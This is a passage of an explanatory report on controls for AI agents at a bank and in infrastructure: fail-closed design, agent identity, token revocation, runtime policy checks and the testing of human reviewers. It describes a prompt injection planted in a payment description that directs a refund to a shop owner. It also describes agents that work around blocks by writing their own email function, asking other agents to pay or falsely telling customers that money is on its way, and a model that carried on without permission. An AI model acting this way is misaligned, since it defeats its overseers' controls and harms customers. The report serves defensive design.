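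The US market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, supports this position. Adopted by the SEC in November 2010, it requires brokers with direct access to the exchanges to have controls reasonably designed to prevent erroneous orders and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. "Reasonably designed" leaves some room for judgement, but a broker that kept trading while its threshold check was down would not be preventing orders that exceed those thresholds.

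Knight Capital broke the rule in 2012 and lost more than $460 million. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It used a router called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. In late July Knight installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers and nobody checked the work. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the switch that had once turned it on. The old function also no longer stopped when an order was complete, because in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much of each order was filled and never retested the function.

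On 1 August the old code received 212 small customer orders and kept sending new orders long after it had filled them. In about 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

Knight had limits, but they did not stop the orders. The account where the unwanted positions built up had a $2 million limit, but it was not linked to the software that sent orders. The firm's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after the trades had happened, and it lagged when trading was heavy. It raised no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so the staff watching it had to know them. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The firm knew how to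 build an automatic stop, because it already had one for some of a single trading group's strategies.

All eight servers were running that morning, so a table of responses to outages would not have helped. The SEC criticised the lack of a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and the lack of a procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The refund agent needs the same kind of control. The bank can count refunds and complaints, and stop all payments as soon as there are more refunds than complaints.

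Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume, and some other investors got worse prices as a result. If Knight had estimated h from its own accounts, it would have left out those investors' losses.

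The Knight case is strong evidence for automatic stops, but it involved conventional software, so it cannot show how often a language model would fail similarly. Stopping would also have done unusually little harm, because Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. Its customers could have taken their orders to another broker, whereas a water company's customers have no alternative supplier.

### Continuity first

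Operators of power, water and transport systems often start from the opposite concern, that the service must continue because stopping it can endanger people. The fullest official statement on AI in this setting is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US agency wrote these voluntary principles with eight other agencies, from seven countries in total, and published them on 3 December 2025. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controllers of a dam or a treatment plant.

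The nine agencies want failsafe mechanisms that let AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's output falls below a performance or safety limit. Incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI, and contracts with suppliers should let the operator switch AI features off.

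The agencies are firmer about safety functions, writing that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may be unreliable and can fabricate plausible but false answers. Safety here means physical safety, which has its own engineering standards. They note, however, that some modern controllers run small predictive models for jobs that include maintaining a known safe state. Language models typically run in the business network instead, using data exported from the control network. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the control network without giving the AI standing access back in, so that a faulty or compromised model has no permanent route to the equipment.

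CISA and its partners recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, because a problem can escalate before staff notice it. Where AI does update control logic, they suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, based on safety thresholds or readings from other sensors. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so operators should keep staff in practice, including at checking the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses.

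The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the AI can fail closed while the service continues. If the grid's engineers can reroute power well without the adviser, losing its recommendations for an hour matters much less. Suppose that practice and good conventional software cut the cost of delay from 50 dollars to 5. Refusing then costs about 5 dollars a call and allowing still costs 10, so the operator should block the adviser when its check fails. The figure of 50 was partly a result of the operator's own choices, since an organisation that lets its fallback deteriorate raises d, and with it the pressure to keep an unchecked AI running.

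A conflict remains when the same control protects both the AI and its fallback. If the identity service is down, failing closed also locks out the engineers who are supposed to take over. Operators can provide a separate emergency login at the site that works without the central service and records each use. A conflict also arises when there is no fallback because the AI does something that people and ordinary software cannot do in time. No failure setting works well in that case, so it is better to deal with the problem before the service depends on the AI.

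The sensible default for the bank is therefore to fail closed on every payment, except where it has written down and capped an exception in advance. For an infrastructure operator, the sensible default is to shut out the AI and keep the service running by conventional means.

### The safe state and the restart

A system that has merely stopped may not be safe. If Knight had halted its router after ten minutes, it would still have held a large pile of unwanted shares that somebody had to sell. The bank therefore has to describe the refund agent's safe state in some detail:

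- The agent makes no payments, and the payment function rejects its credentials.
- New complaints go to the staff queue, and customers receive a standard message that a person will reply.
- Logging continues, or, if the log store is what failed, the agent does nothing that needs a log.
- The bank marks every refund in progress as paid, unpaid or unknown.

The "unknown" label is for requests that timed out. The payment function may have sent the money just before the connection failed, so a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique reference and have the payment function reject any reference it has already used.

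Hasty repairs can make a failure worse. While the bad orders were still going out, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Those servers had been working correctly, and removing the code made them run the old function too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technologists had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to maintain a "known good state" so that they know when to restore a system from a backup.

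The bank should also write the conditions for restarting before it needs them. The refund agent might start again only when all of these hold:

- The repaired component gives the right answers to a set of test requests, including some that it must deny.
- Transaction data is within its maximum age.
- Every server runs the approved version of the software.
- Staff have settled each refund marked as unknown.
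- A named manager has approved the restart, which the agent cannot do for itself.

It is safer to restart in stages, perhaps with a 50-dollar cap for the first hour. Each waiting refund should go through the policy check again, because an approval from before the outage may no longer be valid. Releasing 1,700 cases at once could also overload the service that has just recovered.

During a long outage, someone will want to bypass the check, and staff may improvise a way if the bank has no official one. An override that needs two people, expires after an hour and leaves a record is less dangerous than a shared password. The bank can only find out whether these arrangements work by deliberately breaking components.

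### When the model itself meets a refusal

So far, the software around the model has been what blocks an action, but the model's response to the block also matters. Suppose the payment function rejects an 80-dollar refund because the limit check is down. A model strongly inclined to finish its task might retry fifty times, ask another agent to pay, or tell the customer that the money is on its way. Kaptein and colleagues warn that constraints can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. They describe an agent that writes its own function for sending email, bypassing the email tool that the organisation controls.

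Microsoft has proposed that its in-house AI models must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and that human control ranks above finishing the task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). The proposal is part of a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, which also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The code is meant to guide the development of models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

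Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, so there was no evidence of how well models would follow it. Even a successful version would only make workarounds rarer. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, which suggests that developers cannot take such restraint for granted. The bank should welcome a model that stops when told to, but keep its payment function just as strict.

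Simple measures can make it easier for the agent to stop. The software can tell the agent that a refusal is final and that the staff queue is the only next step. It can also count refusals, then suspend the agent and alert a person after the third refusal on the same complaint.

If the bank scores the agent on refunds completed, its tests will penalise a model that correctly stops and reward one that finds a way round the block. For some of the 1,000 test complaints, the right answer should therefore be to leave the refund unpaid and put the case in the staff queue.

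## Establishing who is acting and on whose authority

In the refund agent's safe state, the payment function rejects the agent's credentials but still serves the bank's staff. This requires it to distinguish the agent's requests from everyone else's. Authentication establishes which agent, person or program is making a request, such as "refund agent 7". Authorisation determines what that party may do, such as issue refunds of up to 500 dollars to the card that made the purchase. Accountability determines who answers for the result, such as the manager in card services.

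When programs share a key, a system cannot identify them, limit their permissions or trace their actions individually. Suppose a refund agent, a reporting script and a contractor's test program all use the same API key, a fixed string that software sends with each request to another system. When a request for a 500-dollar refund arrives, the payment function can verify only that the sender has the key. It must therefore give all three programs as much access as the one that needs the most, and nobody can later prove which of them sent the request. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of August 2026, adds that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

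Letting the agent use an employee's login is no better. If the agent signs in as a clerk called Maria and pays 300 refunds overnight, the records show that Maria paid them. The agent can also do everything else Maria is allowed to do, and the bank cannot block the agent without also blocking her. If Maria later makes a dishonest payment herself, she can blame the agent. This arrangement lacks what security specialists call non-repudiation, which means that a party cannot credibly deny its own actions.

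### One refund, from login to payment

Take the customer who was charged 80 dollars twice. With proper credentials, her refund goes through five steps:

1. The customer logs in and files a complaint. Her login entitles her to see and dispute her own transactions, but not to draw on the bank's refunds account. The power to pay comes from the manager in card services, who has delegated a limited part of it to the agent.
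2. The agent proves its identity. The platform that runs it confirms that this is the approved software and gives it a cryptographic credential of its own, valid for a day. SPIFFE, an open framework for identifying running software, is one way to do this.
3. The agent's software presents that credential, with proof of the customer's login, to the bank's token issuer. The issuer returns a token, a signed digital pass that allows one refund of 80 dollars to the card that made the purchase. It works only at the payment function and expires after five minutes.
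4. The payment function checks the signature, expiry time, amount and card. It also checks that the sender holds a secret key that matches the token, so a thief who has copied only the token cannot use it. A separate policy check then decides whether this payment should go ahead.
5. The token expires. If the bank suspects a problem earlier, it revokes the agent's authority, which means that the issuer stops giving it tokens and the payment function rejects those it already has.

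Existing standards support most of this. OAuth 2.0, the usual protocol for passing limited access from one program to another, covers the third step, although its traditional permissions are coarse, such as "may make payments". An extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer permissions, such as one limited to a specific amount and card. The five-minute lifetime is the example in *Txn-Tokens* (2024), a draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards. The draft describes tokens that accompany a single request through a chain of services.

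The agent's authority shrinks at each handover:

| Holder | What it may do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Manager in card services | Refund any disputed card charge up to 5,000 dollars | 30 days, then renewed |
| Refund agent | Refund up to 500 dollars to the card that made the purchase | One day |
| Token for this complaint | Refund 80 dollars, once, to one card | Five minutes |

If the authority stayed the same size, whoever took over the last program in the chain would have the manager's full powers.

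### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its authority. Suppose a dishonest shop owner writes in the description of a card payment that any software reading it should refund 450 dollars to the owner's card. The refund agent reads the description while looking for the duplicate charge, and its model treats the text as an instruction. The agent then requests the refund. It passes every identity check and the amount is below the payment function's limit, so the shop owner gets the money.

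The agent had the right to pay, but somebody without that right chose the recipient. The token in the third step prevents this as long as the issuer takes the card number from the bank's record of the disputed purchase and not from the model's output. The model can still output a request to pay the shop owner, but its token is valid only for payments to the customer's card.

Employees can exploit the same weakness. For example, a clerk who may refund up to 100 dollars could ask a staff version of the agent to refund 400. If the payment function checks only the agent's limit of 500, the clerk can issue a refund four times larger than they are authorised to make.

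### Authority as a chain

In security, a principal is any party to which a system can grant powers. Existing systems normally check one principal at a time, often the most recent caller, and so lose track of the clerk. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes checking a "composite principal" instead, which is the whole chain of people and programs through which the authority has passed:

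Π = ⟨π₀, π₁, …, πₙ⟩, where πᵢ = (pᵢ, Kᵢ, tᵢ, τᵢ)

Each link records who holds the authority (p), which powers they held when they passed it on (K), when that happened (t) and how long it lasts (τ). The party handing over the authority signs the link, so nobody further down can widen it without breaking a signature. Two rules apply at every handover:

Kᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Kᵢ and τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

The recipient can get the same powers or fewer, for the same time or less. The authority behind an action is then whatever all the links have in common, leaving out any powers that have expired:

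K*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

When the clerk is the first link, the agent can refund at most 100 dollars, even if its own limit is higher. Tallam contrasts this with OAuth flows in which a program exchanges one token for another. In those flows, the program requests the new token's scope, and the structure does not prevent that scope from exceeding what an intermediary held.

The time rule compares durations rather than end dates, so it can let the agent's authority outlast the manager's. On day 29 of 30, the manager could give the agent 20 days of authority without breaking the rule, 19 more than the manager has left. The intersection prevents this, because it excludes the manager's powers once they expire, but only if the payment function checks the whole chain. A payment function that checks only the last link would still accept the agent's requests.

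The refund agent also fits the model awkwardly, because Tallam's chain has one origin and a refund draws on the authority of both the manager and the customer. If the chain started with the customer, the intersection would not include the power to pay, because customers don't have it. The bank should start the chain with the manager and use the customer's login as a condition that limits the payment to her card. Tallam's capabilities can include such conditions.

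A reference implementation of the decision-making component kept authority within bounds in every trial and made each decision in a few microseconds. Tallam argues for the architecture's main guarantees but does not formally prove them, and leaves a full test with live agents to future work. The chain also does not prevent misuse within the agent's limits, so a customer who lies convincingly about a duplicate $80 charge will still be paid.

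### Failing secure when identity is in doubt

The identity system can fail like any other component. If it does, the bank must not accept an old or unverified authority in place of a current one.

| What goes wrong | Tempting response | Fail-secure response |
|---|---|---|
| The token issuer is unreachable | Use a permanent key kept for emergencies | Make no new refunds; send complaints to staff |
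| A token expires partway through a case | Accept it anyway, or extend it | Request a new token and repeat every check |
| The payment function has an old, stored permission | Keep using it until the issuer responds | Discard it at a fixed age and refuse the payment |
| A revoked agent is still running | Assume that revocation has stopped it | Reject its tokens, cut its network access, then stop the program |

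A permanent emergency key is the most dangerous of these shortcuts, because anyone who steals it can crash the issuer and then use the key. Renewals also need care. The IETF draft lets a service swap one token for another partway through a chain, but warns that an issuer that grants these requests too freely could "negate the entire value" of the tokens.

Revocation changes a record but may not stop the agent's program. The agent may still hold valid tokens or have passed some of its authority to another agent. Tallam's procedure for checking an action removes expired powers but has no explicit step for revoked ones. Each link records the powers its holder had at the handover, so if the manager loses the right to approve refunds at noon, a delegation signed that morning still appears valid. The bank would also have to check every link against a current list of revocations.

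### How long to trust a cached permission

A payment function that contacted the issuer before every refund would detect a revocation almost at once, but it would also stop working whenever the issuer was unavailable. Many systems therefore check a token's signature and expiry time locally. Packt's *Managing tokens*, a guide to the login server Keycloak, warns that such applications can keep accepting a token after its session has ended. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, considers real-time revocation ideal and stresses the choice of token lifetime for organisations without it.

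Suppose the bank takes a simpler route than the one above and gives the agent a reusable token for any refund up to 500 dollars. Someone then takes over the agent, and the bank revokes it at 10:00. With these invented settings, the worst case runs as follows:

- The issuer reads the list of revocations once a minute, so it may hand out a last token just before 10:01.
- The token lasts five minutes, until 10:06.
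- The payment function allows for clocks that disagree by up to 30 seconds, so it accepts the token until 10:06:30.
- Just before then, it checks the token once more and stores the answer "valid" for ten minutes, until 10:16:30.

The exposure time after revocation is the sum of these delays:

1 + 5 + 0.5 + 10 = 16.5 minutes

If the attacker makes four 500-dollar refunds a minute, they could take 33,000 dollars in 16.5 minutes, although the bank's daily cap would stop them at 20,000. If the payment function discards the stored answer when the token expires, the exposure falls to 6.5 minutes and the possible loss to 13,000 dollars.

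The bank can also work backwards from the loss it will tolerate. At a loss of 2,000 dollars a minute, a limit of 5,000 dollars allows 2.5 minutes. The revocation list and the clocks account for 1.5 minutes, which leaves one minute for the token lifetime.

These figures are measured from the moment of revocation. If staff take three hours to notice the attack, the attacker can use the agent's credential to get new tokens during that time, so shortening token lifetimes achieves little. The daily cap and the automatic stops matter more in that case.

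Short token lifetimes also make the service more fragile, because an agent with a one-minute token stops working within a minute of the issuer failing. That is tolerable for an agent handling refunds, but may not be for one at a remote pumping station whose network link drops for four hours at a time. The water company could give that agent a longer permission to read sensors, and a very short one, or none, to operate the pumps.

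### Where the standards stand

As of December 2026, NIST has no finished standard for agent identity that the bank could cite. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products, raised the subject in February. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly asked questions about how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation "on behalf of" someone, and how to set minimal permissions for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The standards they were considering included OAuth and SPIFFE.

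*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reported over 600 formal responses and described a demonstration project as planned. In October, NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments, but its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for super intelligence, which some US agencies now write instead of AI.) The project is meant to produce a practice guide with worked examples, which would not be binding on banks.

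The first phase covers agents inside an organisation but excludes agents from untrusted outside sources. This will matter to the bank as soon as customers use their own AI assistants to file complaints. If an assistant logs in with the customer's password, the bank may be unable to tell it from the customer. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user.

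NIST has gone further on tokens in general, and on 15 September it finalised guidelines on protecting them from misuse (NIST, 2026). According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), the guidelines cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. The bank could use them as a benchmark for the third, fourth and fifth steps of its refund.

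Several of the internet standards that would help are unfinished. In its August post, NIST described Transaction Tokens, the IETF draft with the five-minute example, as continuing work on carrying authorisation details along a chain of people and agents. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let a security tool tell an issuer to revoke all of a user's tokens at once. The February version was a draft due to expire on 29 August unless renewed or replaced. Forkast's *What is agent identity* reported that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by mid-2026.

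Government bodies also have difficulty recognising one another's AI agents. In August the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). A benefits office that receives a request from a tax agency's agent therefore needs an agreement with that agency about whose credentials to accept.

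### Weak identity in practice

NIST's August post describes people sharing their passwords with agents, developers using permanent keys because they are the fastest way to get a trial working, and agents running on employees' computers with access to everything the employee can reach. The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry, which show that these practices occur, but it gives no figures on how common they are.

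When an agent asks for permission too often, people start clicking "allow" without reading, and their approval is then weak evidence of who authorised the action. NIST compares this to an attack in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the victim accepts one. Agents can also ask users for information in the middle of a task, including passwords, so a bank that uses an agent to handle refunds should block it from requesting passwords.

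Weak identity would show up in the bank's own records. One account makes payments from two data centres at the same moment, or a clerk appears to work all night. An agent stops working on the day an employee leaves because it was using that employee's login. Some agents have no owner anyone can name.

To show that its own arrangements are sound, the bank needs evidence of the following kinds:

- An inventory that gives each agent its own identity, a named owner and an expiry date for every credential. For a team of agents, it should also hold the delegation rules that Hsu and colleagues require.
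- A search of code, configuration files and logs that finds no usable keys.
- A test in which another program presents a copied token and the payment function refuses it.
- A test in which the agent requests a token for 501 dollars, or for a different customer's card, and the issuer refuses.
- A sample of real refunds, each traced back through the token and the agent to the manager's delegation and the customer's complaint.
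- A timed revocation drill, run while the agent is busy with test payments, that records when the payment function accepts its last request.

The bank should compare the drill result with its calculated exposure time. If it expected at most 6.5 minutes and the last payment goes through after 14 minutes, a system is probably still using a stored permission whose token is no longer valid.

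## Checking each action against policy before it runs

A valid token shows that the refund agent may request 80 dollars for a particular card, but not whether the shop has already returned the money, whether the agent has reached its daily cap, or whether the complaint looks like fraud. The bank therefore also needs to check each proposed payment against written rules and current facts before any money moves.

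### Dividing the work

The bank can't rely on the model's instructions for binding rules, because the model may not follow them. It could instead build checks into the agent's program, which would block some actions. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that these checks run under the agent's authority, so an agent that can write code may be able to bypass them, and the bank can't update or audit them separately from the agent. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary when the agent calls the check and could skip it. They call it enforced when no action can run without going through the check, and only this kind of compliance supports a guarantee.

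The enforcement point sends each proposed action to the policy decision point, which compares it with the rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person. The enforcement point then carries out or blocks the action accordingly. For refunds, the enforcement point is the payment function, because no refund can leave the bank without it. The decision point can be a separate service that many agents share, so compliance staff can change a rule once instead of in every program.

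A decision point cannot block an action by itself. If a programmer sets the payment function to log each "deny" and pay anyway, perhaps while trying out new rules, the bank's policy does not prevent any payments.

### A rule set for refunds

The bank's rules for payments might fit on one page:

1. Deny a refund to any card except the one that made the purchase.
2. Deny a refund larger than the part of the disputed charge that nobody has yet refunded.
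3. Deny if the transaction data is over an hour old, or if the refund would take the day's total above 20,000 dollars.
4. Ask a person if the disputed charge is above 500 dollars, or if refunds on the complaint would total more than 500.
5. Ask a person if there are signs of fraud or the records conflict.
6. Allow a refund for a duplicate or incorrect retail card charge from the last 90 days.
7. Deny everything else.

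If several rules apply, deny overrides ask, and ask overrides allow. Nobody can approve a request once it has been denied, but the complaint still goes to the staff queue and an employee can start over.

When the agent tries to refund the customer who was charged 80 dollars twice, the payment function sends the decision point the agent's identity, the complaint number, the amount and the card. The decision point looks up the purchase, any earlier refunds and the day's total in the bank's own records. The data is ten minutes old and only rule 6 applies, so the decision point allows the refund and the payment function sends the money.

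Another customer is owed 60 dollars, but her card has expired, so she enters the number of her new one. The model requests a refund to that number, and rule 1 denies it. The token issuer should already have refused, but this second check protects the bank if the issuer has a fault. An employee then confirms the customer's identity and pays her another way.

A third customer disputes a hotel charge of 1,200 dollars, and the model proposes three refunds of 400 dollars each. Rule 4 sends the first refund to a person because the disputed charge is above 500 dollars. If the rule counted only the money paid so far, the first refund would be paid automatically, and the check would not step in until the second. The employee who approves the refund pays it under their own authority, because the agent has no authority above 500 dollars.

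Because the rules are ordinary code, the bank can test them without a model by sending prepared requests straight to the decision point. Microsoft (2026) promotes this as a way to prove controls "without model variance" in a guide to building agents on its Foundry platform.

### Singapore's runtime framework

The most detailed proposal from a financial regulator for this kind of check is Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published as a white paper on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa. It is meant for agents that take actions such as starting payments, submitting trading orders or settling insurance claims.

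SAFR puts a checkpoint between each of an agent's decisions and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a "governance envelope", a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components work on this record:

- Agent identity ties the proposed action to a registered agent and verifies it against the registry before any other check begins.
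- The controls repository is the institution's own rulebook, which it compiles from internal policies, regulations, product rules and the mandates that customers have given.
- The disposition engine compares the action with the relevant controls and chooses one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that allows additions but no edits, and that reveals tampering.

The disposition engine is a policy decision point with one extra answer, "observe".

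| Outcome | Effect | How the bank might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-execute | The action runs | 80 dollars to the original card |
| Observe | The action runs, and the system flags it for monitoring | An unusually long case note |
| Escalate | The action waits for a person | A refund on the 1,200-dollar hotel charge |
| Deny | The action does not run | 60 dollars to a new card |

When a payment leaves the bank, "observe" gives no more protection than "auto-execute", so the bank should use "observe" only for actions it can reverse, such as writing a note.

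Fintech News Singapore reports that institutions can build SAFR in two ways. With native integration, the agent produces a governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts an existing agent's calls to other systems. If the agent can reach the payment system without producing a record, native integration is only voluntary compliance. A gateway has the same weakness if some calls can bypass it. With either method, the institution has to show that the agent can't bypass the control.

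Industry members have applied SAFR to payments and treasury work, wealth management, and client engagement. The published use cases come from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. These companies or their parents helped write the framework, so the cases show that it can be built but do not independently test whether it prevents losses.

SAFR is not binding. Baker McKenzie (2026) stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it does not anticipate future guidance. Fintech News Singapore describes it as one potential approach to managing agents' actions. A bank in Singapore could therefore choose a different design, but MAS's separate guidelines on AI risk management, which it put out for consultation in November 2025, would still apply to the bank's agents.

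MAS has since turned to customers' own AI agents. On 19 November its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give AI agents their account logins (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, 2026). A bank can't tell whether such an agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its instructions. The new phase of SAFR will develop a "know your agent" protocol that gives banks information about an agent's identity, the person it represents, and its authority, mandate, origins and reliability. MAS also plans a sandbox in which agents make treasury and customer payments with digital money.

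Hsu and colleagues regard their Profile and runtime checks such as SAFR as two halves of one mechanism, because without the Profile an outsider cannot inspect the limits that the software enforces.

### Steps that are harmless apart

Most of the refund rules apply to one request at a time. Suppose the bank lets the agent write its own replies to customers instead of sending standard notices. The agent is allowed to read a fraud investigator's note on an account, because it needs to know whether to refer the case, and it is also allowed to email the customer. But if it reads the note and then writes to the customer, it could reveal that the bank is investigating them. A rule based only on the type of action would have to ban either the reading or the writing, and the agent needs to do both.

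Kaptein and colleagues therefore want rules to cover the agent's path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. They define each policy as a function

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- P is the path so far, including the inputs and outputs of each step.
- s\* is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- Σ is shared information about what other agents have done.

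A policy returns the probability that the next action would break it. Most practical policies return only 0 or 1. Ordinary access control is the special case that considers only the agent and the type of action.

| Rule for the refund agent | Information it needs |
|---|---|
| Do not start if the agent's software differs from the registered version | A |
| Do not pay any card except the original | s\* and the bank's record of the purchase |
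| Do not send a free-text message after reading a fraud note | P and s\* |
| Ask a person before refunding to a card that another agent linked in the last 14 days | s\* and Σ |

The last rule covers the thief who uses the card agent and the refund agent together, since neither agent's path alone would reveal the problem.

The software can check the path before each step by keeping a short running summary instead of rereading the whole history. The summary might record the most sensitive data the agent has read, whether a person has approved anything, and the number of steps taken. Kaptein and colleagues expect the added delay to be modest compared with the time the language model takes.

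For policies that return probabilities, they combine the results into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If one policy returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The score equals the chance of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two policies that react to the same sensitive file would count its risk twice. The inputs may not be true probabilities either. The paper's example policy on data leaks divides the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed by the top of the scale, so level 3 of 5 gives 0.6 regardless of how often such emails cause harm.

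The overall risk budget also has a gap. It adds up the scores from each task's last step, but the data-leak policy returns zero for any action that sends nothing outside. An agent that emailed sensitive data and then wrote a case note could finish with a score of zero. The bank would do better to use the highest score from any step in each task.

The paper is useful to the bank mainly because it shows which rules the bank cannot write without a history. A handful of yes-or-no rules on the path would probably be enough for the refund agent, and the bank would not have to estimate probabilities.

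### Missing and out-of-date evidence

A correct rule can give the wrong answer if the facts have changed since the data was collected. Suppose the shop returns the 80 dollars itself at 10:05. The agent's data dates from 9:50, well within the one-hour limit, so the duplicate charge still looks outstanding and the customer is refunded twice. A one-hour limit may be fine for a customer's address but too long for the status of a disputed charge.

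Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Authority*, built a control system for financial agents around this problem. Their system, SAGE-Fin, turns each proposal into a structured request with a list of the evidence it needs. Anything missing, stale or invalid goes into what they call coverage debt. The software then takes the lowest of several limits:

A = A_base ∧ A_coverage ∧ A_state ∧ A_regime

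The symbol ∧ means "whichever is lower". The limits depend on the type of request, the missing evidence, the current state of the account and market, and, where relevant, an estimate of broader market conditions. A strong result on one factor cannot make up for a gap in another. If the system's record of a customer's account tier is too old, for example, the agent gives general directions for finding the fee instead of quoting a number. If a proposed trade lacks an estimate of how far the price might move during execution, the system allows only a simulated trade.

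SAGE-Fin also issues receipts that each permit one exact action, and it checks them again when the agent tries to use them. A receipt for an earlier stage, such as setting money aside for a trade, does not permit the trade itself. At the bank, an employee's approval of a 700-dollar refund should therefore cover only that amount and that card, and should lapse if the shop repays the customer before the bank does.

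Tang and colleagues tested the design on 616 cases they had written themselves. The prototype gave the same yes-or-no answer as their reference version in all 616, and 22 software tests covered selected paths. The researchers say this shows that the prototype conforms to the specification, but doesn't independently establish how accurately it judges safety. Both versions will allow anything the specification wrongly allows.

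SAGE-Fin's real-world evidence on stale account data is a single incident. Before SAGE-Fin existed, the customer-service system at an unnamed digital-asset platform had three failures, and it caught none of them. One involved stale account evidence, another involved missing information about whether to pass a case on, and in the third the agent repeated an answer after the conversation had moved on. The failures show that the problem occurs in practice, but not how often, and SAGE-Fin's handling of them was reconstructed afterwards.

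The platform later used the part of SAGE-Fin that checks replies to customers. A team separate from the developers reviewed it and judged it very useful, but the platform did not allow any figures to be published. The bank could borrow the idea of evidence with an expiry date, but because this part of SAGE-Fin does not control payments, the bank would have to measure for itself how many bad refunds the idea prevents.

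### Testing the people who approve

When the decision point refers a payment to a person, the check depends on whether that person reviews it carefully. Under Singapore's January 2026 national framework for agentic AI, organisations should define significant checkpoints that require human approval, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Kaptein and colleagues warn that a reviewer given a large amount of context under time pressure may approve without real scrutiny, and that a manipulated agent can reach the approval step through a series of steps that look innocent. They offer no measurements, so the bank has to produce its own.

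Approval times are the easiest evidence to collect. If checking a hotel charge means opening the card record, the booking and any earlier complaints, but half of all approvals take under six seconds, reviewers are approving many charges without checking them. Slow approvals are weaker evidence of checking, because the reviewer may have been away from the desk. The bank should therefore also record which documents the reviewer opened.

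The share of proposals that reviewers reject or correct is harder to interpret. If they reject almost nothing, the agent may be very good or the reviewers may have stopped reading. The bank can tell these apart by adding proposals it knows are wrong, such as a refund for ten times the disputed amount or for a charge the shop has already returned. Airports test their security screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags.

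Suppose the bank plants 50 wrong proposals over a month and reviewers catch 40, or 80%. Over the same period they reject or correct 16 of 1,000 real proposals. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 1,000 contained about 16 / 0.8 = 20 errors, and four got through. With only 50 planted cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%, so reviewers could have missed between two and eight errors.

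This estimate assumes that reviewers never reject a correct proposal and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. The second assumption is weaker because some errors, such as a misplaced decimal point, are easy to notice, while others, such as a convincing lie about a hotel stay, are hard. The bank should therefore plant both kinds and report the results separately.

The planted cases must also be harmless. They should use test accounts, and the payment function should block them even after a reviewer approves them. Reviewers should see nothing that marks these cases as tests. Staff should know that the bank runs such tests, but not when.

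If reviewers miss too many bad refunds, the remedy may be to send them fewer cases. A rule that refers every complaint above 100 dollars would produce many easy approvals and train reviewers to approve without checking. Reviewers should also see the bank's own records before the model's summary, because a fluent summary can make a bad refund look routine.

### Where the check can fail

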